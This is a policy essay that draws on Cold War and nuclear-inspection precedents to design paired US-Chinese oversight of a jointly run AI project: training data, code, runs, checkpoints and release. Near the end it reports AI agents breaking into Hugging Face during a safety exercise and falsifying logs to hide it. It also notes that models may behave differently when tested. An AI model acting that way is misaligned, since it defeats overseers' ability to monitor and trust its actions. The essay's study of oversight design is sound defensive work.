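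The year 2000 computer problem gave both sides a reason to resume. Many older computers stored only the last two digits of the year and might read 2000 as 1900. Officials worried that a warning computer might fail or falsely report an attack, though they didn't expect missiles to launch themselves. On 13 September 1999 the two defence ministers agreed to open the Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability at Peterson Air Force Base, outside the main American warning centre in nearby Cheyenne Mountain.

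Eighteen Russian officers worked there from 21 December to 16 January, according to Steinbruner's *The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance*, while the Jamestown Foundation's *Joint Russian-U.S. Military Effort Reflects Ongoing Tensions* gives 19. Each shift had three American officers, three Russian officers and two American military translators. The Washington Times (1999) reported that they kept watch 24 hours a day from 30 December.

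American satellites would detect the heat of a rocket and radars would track it. Staff in Cheyenne Mountain then processed the readings and sent the joint room only seven facts about each launch:

- when the missile took off
- where it started
- its direction
- when it would land
- where it would land
- the type of booster
- whether there was one missile or several

The Russians never saw the raw readings, from which an expert might have worked out how faint a flame the satellites could detect or how quickly. The joint watch also covered only missiles with a range of 500 kilometres or more. American officials promised to report other events that a computer fault might cause, such as an aircraft straying into foreign airspace, according to TerraDaily.

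The Americans had wanted both countries' data in the room, but Russia supplied no electronic data, although its officers could pass on information by telephone. Russian officials refused because sharing the data would have revealed their system's strengths and weaknesses, an American official said in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia to Jointly Staff Missile Center*. Some analysts thought the Russians mainly wanted to hide how far the system had decayed.

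Precise limits were harder to keep in practice than to set on paper. Before midnight on New Year's Eve, the joint teams detected three short-range Scud missiles that Russia had fired into Chechnya. The missiles' range was well below the 500-kilometre limit, but the Russian officers apparently learned that American sensors had seen them. The damage was probably slight, because the United States openly acknowledged afterwards that it had routinely watched such launches.

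If the officers saw a launch, they could discuss it and call Moscow on a secure line, but they couldn't fire or delay a missile, or order anyone else to. The main surprise of the night was Yeltsin's resignation. The officers detected no unexpected missiles, so the centre never had to resolve a false alarm, the task it was built for.

In 1983, sunlight on clouds caused a Soviet satellite system to report five American missiles, and a lieutenant colonel rightly judged the warning false. If a similar false alarm had occurred in 2000, the Russians in Colorado could have told Moscow that the American system showed no launch. Moscow would then have had to decide whether to believe the country it suspected of attacking, because its officers could have confirmed what was on the screen but not whether the staff in Cheyenne Mountain had left anything out.

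In an old panel discussion reproduced by Fox News (2015), Geoffrey Forden of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that Russia would not rely on American information in a period of tension. He wanted Washington to help repair Russia's own system instead. His objection is strongest for a real crisis. When tensions were low, an American report that no missiles were in flight would at least have given a Russian general one more reason to wait.

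Russia exposed much less than the United States did and had withdrawn an earlier proposal to place American officers in Moscow. Washington accepted the imbalance because a mistaken Russian launch would have hit the United States. The arrangement was temporary, so neither government had to decide how much it would reveal in a normal year.

### Why the permanent centre never opened

On 4 June 2000 Clinton and Russia's new president, Vladimir Putin, agreed to set up a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. The White House's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2000) describes a more equal arrangement than the one in Colorado. Each country would appoint a head, and the two heads would have equal rights. Two Americans and two Russians would work each shift. Both governments would supply data and split the costs.

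The building's staff would have been less balanced, since 81 of the 97 were to be Russian, including 50 guards and supervisors. The two heads would manage the guards together, and a joint commission had to approve the number of guards, but a visiting American would still have been among guards employed by the Russian state.

Each side would process its data before sharing it and would not specify which sensor had detected a launch. The exchange would start with long-range missiles and most space launches, then extend to shorter-range missiles in two further phases. The joint commission had to agree to each step.

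Steinbruner feared that such filtering might create suspicion instead of reassurance. The reports would have given a missile's direction only to the nearest degree. Over a 10,000-kilometre flight, that rounding alone could shift the calculated landing point by up to about 55 kilometres to either side. The reports would also have shown whether there was one missile or several, but not whether there were three or 300. A Russian commander could have used them to identify a peaceful rocket launch, but he would have lacked the details he most needed in an attack.

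A dispute over liability, rather than these limits, kept the centre from opening. Article 15 of the memorandum banned construction until the two governments had agreed who would be liable for damage, and they couldn't agree. The Bush administration put the project under review in January 2001. That June, according to Steinbruner, the building stood abandoned on an overgrown lot.

Seven years later, lawyers were still discussing liability. The U.S. State Department's *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008), a cable to the American embassy in Moscow, lists accidents that worried the Americans, such as a drunken visitor wrecking the computers or a crash in the car park. The Russian lawyers provisionally accepted that the governments would not sue each other and that American officials would have some protection. But they wanted American contractors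 to buy insurance and obey Russian law like anybody else. The leader of the Russian team said he could not justify an exemption to the Russian parliament.

In 2009 and 2010 the two presidents revived the idea. In *Russia, U.S. Working on Joint Launch Notification*, Collina (2010) attributed the long delay first to tax and liability issues, then to Russian objections to American missile defences. The memorandum's ten-year term was due to end in June 2010 unless both governments extended it.

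The legal problem could probably have been solved. In 2006 the two governments settled liability for a plutonium disposal project, which involved far more dangerous material than an office of computers would. The more likely obstacle was that neither government wanted the centre enough to overrule its own lawyers and tax officials. The Colorado centre took only about fourteen weeks from signing to the Russians' arrival, because the new year set a fixed deadline and the Americans already had a building.

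### Argentines inspect Brazil, and Brazilians inspect Argentina

Argentina and Brazil went further than the United States and Russia by sending experts into each other's plants. Under military rule, both had developed ways to enrich uranium outside international inspection, and each worried about what the other might do with the uranium. Relations improved under civilian governments, and in July 1991 the two countries created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Its inspectors check that neither country diverts nuclear material to weapons.

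Argentines inspect Brazilian plants and Brazilians inspect Argentine ones. Each government nominates its own inspectors, and a commission with two members from each country appoints them. According to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), the inspectors work in their own country's nuclear industry, and ABACC calls them up for particular missions rather than employing them full time. A permanent secretariat of six Argentines and six Brazilians runs the system, and its two most senior officials, the secretary and the deputy, swap jobs every year.

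ABACC relies on inspectors' ties to their governments, which UNMOVIC tried to loosen when the UN reformed its inspections in Iraq. An Argentine engineer has good reason to inspect a Brazilian plant closely, and knows from their regular work how an operator might hide a loss of uranium.

The figures for 2024 show how much work each side did.

| | Argentina | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality of the inspectors | Brazilian | Argentine |
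| Facilities | 50 | 25 |
| Inspections | 52 | 60 |
| Of these, unannounced | 2 | 15 |
| Visits to verify a plant's design | 39 | 22 |
| Days of inspection work | 156 | 387 |
| Inspectors called up | 27 of 53 | 28 of 47 |

Brazil received more than twice as many days of inspection as Argentina, partly because its Angra 2 power station was moving used fuel into dry storage, which required inspectors to be there almost continuously from April to September. On average, Argentine inspectors who were called up worked about 14 days that year, and Brazilians about six. Two countries can therefore be equally open to inspection without receiving equal numbers of visits, as long as each can see why the numbers differ.

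Under an agreement that took effect in 1994, ABACC carries out joint inspections with the IAEA, which ABACC's inspectors coordinate. The two agencies also share surveillance equipment, and ABACC owned 47 of their 80 cameras in Argentina and Brazil in 2024. In any paired arrangement, the two governments might agree to overlook each other's cheating, and the IAEA's presence addresses this weakness. ABACC has reported that both countries kept their promises, and outsiders would have less reason to believe this if only Argentines and Brazilians had checked.

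ABACC was still active in late 2026. It carried out 119 inspections in 2025, up from 108 in 2023, and had 98 inspectors, according to its website. In October 2026 ten new Argentine inspectors took its introductory course. On 3 November it hosted officials from both governments and the IAEA in Rio de Janeiro to discuss their joint agreement.

Brazil's plan for nuclear-powered submarines may test the arrangement. Inspectors will want to account for the fuel, while the navy will want to hide the reactor's design and the submarines' movements. Grossi, the IAEA's head, said ABACC would become more important as the plan advanced, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

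ABACC is weaker evidence than Berlin about working through a crisis, because Argentina and Brazil were already becoming friendlier when they founded it. But inspection probably helped keep their old suspicions from returning, and both governments had something to lose by stopping it. If Brazil had shut out Argentine inspectors, it could hardly have expected to keep inspecting Argentina.

### Were these easy cases?

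Nobody at these posts could take the other side's main secret, whereas an engineer who copies a checkpoint has the whole model. A Soviet controller learned about flights that Soviet radar could have followed anyway. The Russians in Colorado saw a few facts about each launch, which weren't enough to rebuild an American satellite.

The objection is largely right about Berlin. In Colorado, though, the secrecy problem was easy only because the Americans had already found a way to share the results of their highly secret warning system without revealing how it worked. Steinbruner expected that a government unwilling to give up any secrecy would get little reassurance in return. The precedent is therefore useful where a rival needs only an answer, such as whether a launch took place, and much less useful where staff must handle the secret itself.

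ABACC comes closer to that situation, because its inspectors are experts from another country's nuclear industry who enter enrichment plants whose designs are valuable secrets. In December 2025 it trained six of its own inspectors and six from the IAEA in procedures for Brazil's enrichment plants, partly at the plant in Resende (ABACC (2025)). But inspectors can weigh and sample uranium without studying the machines, and during a dispute with the IAEA in 2004 Brazil kept its centrifuges at Resende behind panels. An inspector who memorised a useful detail would still have only a small part of a design that takes years to build, whereas a stolen model checkpoint works as soon as someone loads it onto suitable computers.

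The Moscow centre counts against the objection. Its staff would have seen carefully filtered data, so on this view it should have been easy too, yet it never opened. Keeping the main secret out of the room may be necessary for rivals to work together, but it clearly isn't enough. They also need reasons to start soon and to keep going.

It also mattered whether one side could hold up the work by refusing consent. Western aircraft flew regardless of what the Soviet officer stamped, and the Americans would have kept watching for missiles if the Russians had left Colorado. The Moscow centre needed both governments' agreement to start construction and to begin each new phase. A rule that no model checkpoint may leave without the consent of both an American and a Chinese engineer would deliberately make the work depend on both sides in the same way. Berlin's 45 years are therefore better evidence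 that rivals can watch the same work than that they can share a veto over it.

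## Applying the rules to a jointly run AI project

Researchers have written several plans for checking an international agreement on AI, and in autumn 2026 two American companies arranged for outside examiners to work inside them. None of these plans or arrangements appears to require nationals of rival states to share a station. Whoever drafts a charter for a joint project will have to borrow some rules from earlier mixed-nationality crews and inspection teams and write the rest from scratch.

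### What researchers have proposed

Scher and Thiergart ask how the American and Chinese governments could each check that the other was keeping an agreement. Their simplest answer is to send international inspectors into data centres to count the chips and set up cameras, so that nobody can move the chips unnoticed. They also expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well. Like IAEA inspectors, the data-centre inspectors would check a site that somebody else runs.

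*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to catch a violation. Three use equipment: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. Governments could start using these three soonest, since they need no new technology, but whistleblowing works only if someone who knows about a violation is willing to report it. An engineer from a rival state would be more willing than most, which is an argument for paired staffing that the paper's summary doesn't make.

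*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have the United States and China each run an independent verification effort using the same declarations, monitoring data and inspection results. Any member could demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory. Neither rival would have to admit the other's engineers to its daily work, but each would depend on records that others had collected.

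Plans for building AI jointly tend to involve allies. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a project led by the United States with its allies, and leaves agreements with adversaries to the last of five phases. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that governments could at least develop verification tools together. It cites a 1988 experiment in which the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested ways to check a limit on nuclear tests by measuring ground vibrations.

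### Outside examiners inside AI companies

On 15 October 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wanted outsiders to see the evidence and report their conclusions. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what they cover.

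OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering access to checkpoints, source code, training data and staff where an assessment needs it. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research, one of the four, said it would send six people for four months to look for signs that models undermine the controls on them. Another of the four, the research lab Transluce, agreed to a six-week stay, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

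*OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) objects that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the team and chooses which employees they may speak to. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive promised in September. A company could use its power of approval to keep out whoever is most likely to find a problem, as a host state uses its veto over inspectors. Apollo Research's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work is a partial remedy, because it can let outsiders learn that OpenAI withheld something, even if they may not learn what.

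These examiners are a useful model for the access a watcher needs, but a poor one for relations between rivals, because the companies chose the organisations they come from and their published terms give them the right to report but not to stop the work.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After a summit in September 2026, the American and Chinese governments announced a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

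Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the governments to notify each other of accidents but not to cooperate on the technology. One of them, Paul Triolo, thought the channel would need dedicated technical staff. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of 17 November, public statements hadn't specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent later said that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from their meeting included this.

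American chip policy meanwhile moved the other way. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A joint data centre in a third country would presumably need an exemption before a Chinese engineer could start a training run there.

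### Rules for every station

A charter could begin with the Open Skies personnel list, under which a person is accepted if no one objects within 30 days. The list should also give the stations each person may work at, since a government might accept someone as a data engineer but not want them near the checkpoints. The charter would also need to ban rejections based on nationality and limit the number of unexplained rejections each year, and neither rule comes from a precedent.

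A jointly run AI project could borrow NATO's idea of a common test for each post, and the American two-person rule, which requires both people to understand the task and keep watching it. It could also adopt the search for hidden equipment and the list of inspectors' tools from Open Skies, but any device that could have stored part of the model would have to stay inside the data centre permanently.

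The best precedent for record-keeping is the official who initialled a note that he had seen a particular roll of film changed. The digital equivalent of the roll's label is a hash, or fingerprint, a short string of characters that a program calculates from the whole file. Changing even one of the model's weights produces a different string, so two engineers who sign a hash are signing for one exact file.

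A tampered-with computer could display the wrong fingerprint, so each state should supply its own computer and the fingerprint should be calculated on both. This extends Baker and colleagues' suggestion of using small groups of computers that both sides can physically secure. Every member of the project should also receive the log. Otherwise the two governments could agree to overlook each other's copying. The IAEA's presence reduces this danger in Argentina and Brazil.

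The stations would differ mainly in who serves there, who can stop the work and what the pair signs.

| Station | Named people | Who may stop the work | What both sides sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | A data engineer from each state | Either engineer, by withholding approval | The data's fingerprint, its sources and what the pair removed |
| Code changes | A software engineer from each state, neither of whom wrote the change | Either engineer, by withholding approval | The change, the reason for it and the test results |
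| Launching a run | A senior official from each state for the plan; an operator from each state on every shift | Either official before the start; either operator for up to eight hours during the run | The plan, then a record of each shift |
| Checkpoints | A custodian from each state | Either custodian, with no time limit on refusing an export or deletion | The file's fingerprint, its destination and the members' written request |
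| Release | Two examiners and a senior official from each state | Either government, by withholding approval | The examiners sign the test report; the officials sign the decision |

### Approving the training data

The first pair inspects the text that the model will learn from. They need to see the text itself, where it came from, and which programs filtered it. A large model learns from far more text than two people could read in their lives, so they have to sample it. Each engineer should choose half of the sample at random, so that nobody preparing the data can predict which documents the other side will open.

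Random sampling can detect widespread tampering but is likely to miss rare cases. If one document in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 30,000 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. If one in a million is harmful, the chance falls to about 3 per cent. The engineer also has to recognise a harmful document when it appears in the sample. The pair should therefore spend much of their time checking the sources and the filtering programs, and asking the reasons for any late additions.

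Once both have signed, they lock the data and record its fingerprint, much as Open Skies crews sealed their film. The sampling rule is new, because nobody had to search Open Skies film for a few harmful frames.

### Changing the code

Engineers keep changing the code during a project to fix faults and make training faster. The second engineer must see the whole change, not a summary, along with its test results. The pair then watch a computer build the working program from the approved code and sign its fingerprint. Otherwise, the data centre might run a different program from the one they approved.

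NIST's catalogue of security controls already recommends two approvals for powerful commands, and Open Skies members had to document their image-processing software for one another. The new requirements are that the two approvals come from rival states and that neither reviewer wrote the change.

A charter could let either engineer act alone in an emergency to restore the last version that both had approved. This would stop a faulty program quickly without introducing code that the other side hasn't seen, though writing a new fix would still take two people.

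### Launching and watching a run

An Open Skies crew submitted a route before it flew. Similarly, the staff of a joint AI centre could submit a plan before a training run, listing the data and code by fingerprint, the number of chips, the dates, and how often the system will save checkpoints. A senior official from each state would sign the plan. Belfield suggests that regulators might eventually have to approve the largest runs in advance, after the developer has argued that the risks are acceptably low. Open Skies allowed eight hours for agreeing on a route, which would be far too short for a training plan. 30 days seems more realistic.

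During the run, the operators compare what the chips are doing with the plan. Scher and Thiergart describe bookkeeping in which a data centre accounts for its chips' working time and shows that too little is left over for a forbidden run. Suppose the plan calls for 10,000 chips over 60 days, or 14.4 million chip-hours. If the operators can't account for 5 per cent of that, the missing 720,000 chip-hours would be enough to run 1,000 chips for 30 days on something else. The second operator therefore needs to see the same control screen as the first, and readings from power meters that both states have inspected.

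The pair could also pick a stretch of training between two checkpoints and repeat it on separate computers. The result should come very close to the later checkpoint but may not match it exactly, because chips working in parallel can add numbers in a different order. The two governments would have to agree beforehand on how much difference to accept, and a cheat could hide small changes within that limit.

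Open Skies offers no precedent for the power to stop a run, since its monitors couldn't interfere with the crew. Operators can save a checkpoint, pause the run and later continue from the same point, whereas a crew can't stop an aircraft in mid-air. Letting either operator pause the run is therefore fairly safe, although it can be expensive. An eight-hour pause on 10,000 chips wastes 80,000 chip-hours, and a government that wanted to delay the project could order its operator to report a fault every week.

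For that reason, the operator's pause should end after eight hours unless a senior official from the operator's state confirms it and explains it in writing to every member. Open Skies required a similar explanation from a state that prohibited a flight, but nobody could rule on whether the explanation was adequate. A joint project could have engineers from other members make that ruling within a few days. They could decide whether the run had departed from its plan, but they would have no more authority over an unrelated dispute between the two governments than the Open Skies commission had.

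### Storing and exporting checkpoints

The risk of theft is greatest where the checkpoints are stored. A run that saves a two-terabyte checkpoint every six hours for 60 days produces 240 copies, or 480 terabytes. The system should save them automatically to storage that neither custodian can open alone. Deleting one should also require both custodians, because a thief or saboteur might want to destroy the evidence. An empty disk wouldn't prove that nobody had copied its contents earlier, a problem that also applies to the raw digital images from Open Skies flights.

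It is usually safest to answer a request for a copy by bringing the examiners to the model. Scher and Thiergart likewise favour keeping weights inside a closely monitored data centre. If a copy must leave, both custodians check the members' request, compare fingerprints and seal the storage device together. Another pair should receive it at the other end, because joint control ends as soon as the file reaches a building with staff from only one side.

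Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the data that enters and leaves a group of chips, so that the chips can answer questions in text but can't take part in a large training run elsewhere. A similar limit on the building's outside connection could slow theft of the weights. At one megabyte a second, a two-terabyte file would take about 23 days to send, which would give the custodians time to notice. The centre would still have to search people at the door, since someone could carry the weights out on a portable drive.

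These precautions would have to work against a government. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of security for AI companies, and Belfield wrote in 2024 that none had reached the third, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees. In a joint centre, some of the staff may be working for an intelligence service that the highest levels are meant to keep out.

### Approving a release

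The examiners confirm that they are testing the right checkpoint, run the agreed tests, and add some that the developers haven't seen. Each state's examiners should see the model's full answers as well as the scores, because a score can hide a dangerous failure among thousands of harmless replies. They should also test earlier checkpoints. Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test.

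As with an Open Skies mission report, signing would commit the four examiners only to a record of which model they tested, how they tested it, and what it did. They wouldn't have to agree that the model was safe. If they disagreed about a result, each side could add a separate note, much as METR may publicly question Anthropic's redactions.

The senior officials make the decision itself, and each government would have a veto over it. None of the precedents let one rival permanently block something the other wanted to do. A state that already had a good model of its own might refuse every release to keep the others from getting a better one. The charter could require the refusing state to name a test that the model had failed and let the project resubmit the model after fixing the problem. Belfield describes national regulators similarly demanding more tests or safeguards before they allow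 a release. The charter's requirement would expose a dishonest refusal but not overcome it, because a determined government could always propose another test.

### How many engineers each state needs

Release decisions happen only a few times a year, but the other four stations would have to be ready day and night. For illustration, three shifts a day at four stations would come to 84 shifts a week for each state. If each engineer works five shifts a week, each state would need 17 people.

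If the rival then rejects six of the 17, the remaining 11 can cover 55 shifts, or about 65 per cent of those needed. Six of 17 is roughly the proportion that Iran removed from the IAEA's core group of inspectors in 2023. To have 17 people left after losing a third, a state needs the rival to accept about 26.

| Engineers available to one state | Shifts they can cover | Share of the 84 needed |
|---|---|---|
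| 17 | 85 | All |
| 11, after the rival rejects six of 17 | 55 | About 65 per cent |
| 26 | 130 | All, with nine people in reserve |
| 17, after the rival rejects nine of 26 | 85 | All |

Holidays and illness raise these numbers. If each engineer is available for 44 weeks a year, the state needs 20 people instead of 17, and 30 accepted names instead of 26.

The example also assumes that anyone can work at any station, but few engineers could. If each person is qualified for only one, a station with 21 shifts a week needs five people. A rival that rejected all five checkpoint custodians would close that station, even if the state had 15 other engineers on site. Training people for two stations would make such a rejection less damaging but would widen each engineer's access. A sensible compromise might be to combine the data and code stations and keep the checkpoint custodians separate.

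Rejections also leave the rejecting state's own engineers idle, since they can't work without a partner, but that won't deter a government that wants to slow the project down.

The charter also has to specify what happens if a government recalls all its staff, as Germany did with its AWACS crew members over the Mediterranean in 2011. If the work stops until the engineers return, either government can end the project by calling its own home. If the work continues without them, each government has a reason to drive the other's people out. One solution is to make the rule depend on why the posts are empty. If a state recalls its own staff, the run could pause at the next checkpoint, and after 30 days the state would lose its right to stop the work. The 30 days wouldn't start if the posts were empty because the rival had rejected the state's staff. In either case, nobody could export a checkpoint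 without the missing custodian, and the members would have to decide separately whether to seal or destroy the stored copies.

### A copy for each side

Under Open Skies, both states could keep copies of the same pictures, but the two governments in a joint AI project can't share copies of the weights as freely, because each would then have the model.

Both sides can keep the logs, file fingerprints and test reports. These records would show whether two files are identical and who handled them, but not what a model would do in an untested situation. To settle a dispute about that, the members would have to examine the original model. The centre therefore needs a sealed reference copy that can be opened only when both custodians are present, and it must guard that copy too.

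If a charter entitled every member to the finished model, the theft of the final checkpoint would matter much less, although earlier checkpoints and the working methods could still be valuable. But each government could then train its own copy further for any purpose, and the pairs at the data centre would no longer control anything that mattered. To keep lasting control, a project would have to hold the weights in the data centre and let members use the model from outside.

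### What the watcher learns

Open Skies monitors watched equipment that any member could buy, but an engineer who spends six months beside a training run learns which data improved the model, how colleagues fixed a run that was going wrong, and which promising ideas failed. Searching the engineer at the door can turn up a portable drive but can't remove this knowledge.

Anthropic's terms for METR suggest how much companies worry about revealing the design of their models. Anthropic chose METR, an American nonprofit, yet CNA reports that even METR's embedded team may not see the design of the company's models. A Chinese engineer at the code station would have to see that design to know whether a change to it was legitimate.

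The American officers in Colorado avoided a similar problem by showing their Russian colleagues only a few facts about each missile launch. The same approach could work at the launch station, where a watcher might need only the number of chips in use and the power they draw. It would not work for code, because the second engineer has to read it in full.

Whichever state was ahead would bear most of the loss. Bessent said in November that American laboratories needed to maintain their lead, according to The Straits Times, so Washington would have more to lose from open stations than Beijing. The project could narrow that difference by using methods both sides already knew. It would then probably build a weaker model than the leading companies could, and the members would have to decide whether they wanted the project for its safety or its results.

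### Months instead of hours

An observation flight had to finish within 96 hours of the aircraft's arrival, but a 60-day run has 180 shifts at each of the four stations that work around the clock, or 720 in total. Something can go unrecorded at each change of shift. Most shifts will also be dull, and people who watch a screen for weeks without seeing a violation tend to stop looking closely.

A long run also gives an intelligence service time to study the other state's engineers and find one with debts or a grievance. Two engineers who share night shifts for months may become friends, which makes the work more pleasant but may make them slower to report each other. Rotating partners helps with both problems, but it also spreads knowledge of the project to more people, who will eventually take it home with them.

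Relations between the governments can also change during a run. New American restrictions on chips came less than eight weeks after the September summit at which Trump and Xi agreed to set up an incident channel. The officers in Berlin kept working through far worse crises, but the Western flights never depended on the Soviet officer's consent. A training run that needs two signatures could stall in its sixth week because of a dispute over Taiwan or tariffs. Signing off the whole run at the start would reduce that risk, as long as only changes to the plan needed new approval.

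### Testing software

Anyone could judge the sharpness of an Open Skies camera by looking at its picture of the test bars. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out that nuclear verification generally depends on physical measurements like this. In their example, a 1987 treaty banned only one of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, and inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. Fujimoto and Benz find no comparable measurement that would reveal in advance what harm an AI system might do.

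A fingerprint can prove that the program on the computer is the one the engineers reviewed, but not that they understood it or that the chips carry it out faithfully. According to Baker and colleagues, scanning a chip to confirm that its circuits match the published design is an open research problem, and untrusted suppliers are among the severe security challenges. Chinese engineers at a joint centre that used American-designed chips would have to accept some risk that the hardware did something its makers hadn't disclosed.

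The governments could work on these problems before agreeing to train anything together. The 1988 experiment is a good precedent, because both sides learned to trust a measuring method without handing over a weapon. American and Chinese engineers could practise on a small model that neither government considered secret. One team would alter the model or its code, and the other would try to find the change. The results would show how often a pair misses something, which nobody now knows.

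### When AI agents do the work

The older arrangements assumed that people did the work, so watching them was a way to control it. AI companies now leave much of their work to AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. This self-reported figure measures the amount of code, not its importance. Even so, an observer beside one of the company's engineers would probably see the engineer reading an agent's suggestions and accepting most of them.

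Agents could submit more changes than two reviewers can properly check. If agents submitted 100 changes during an eight-hour shift, the two engineers would have less than five minutes for each, even without a break. They would soon be approving, in good faith, changes they hadn't understood, and the log would show both signatures beside each one.

Agents can also interfere with the record. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. According to Mother Jones, the outside researchers who investigated had six days on site and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to other AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, said the output of these other agents often left out key details or was wrong.

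A charter could extend joint accountability to AI agents by assigning each one to two named engineers, one from each state, who answer for what it does. Agents could propose changes but not approve them, and they would have no access to the log, the checkpoint storage or the outside connection. None of the precedents includes such rules, because their crews and inspectors, unlike AI agents, could not start hundreds of copies of themselves.

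Each state might also bring its own AI model to check the other's work, with the engineers reading whatever either model flagged. But each state would have to install its model in a building full of the rival's engineers, who might copy it. It would therefore probably send an older or already published model, which might miss what a newer agent had done. Scher and Thiergart suggest a single AI system that both sides trust, but acknowledge that this depends on favourable developments in the technology.

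Two engineers are therefore likely to be more useful at the checkpoint store than at the code station. If the centre exports only a few copies a year, the engineers can spend a whole day checking each one by hand.
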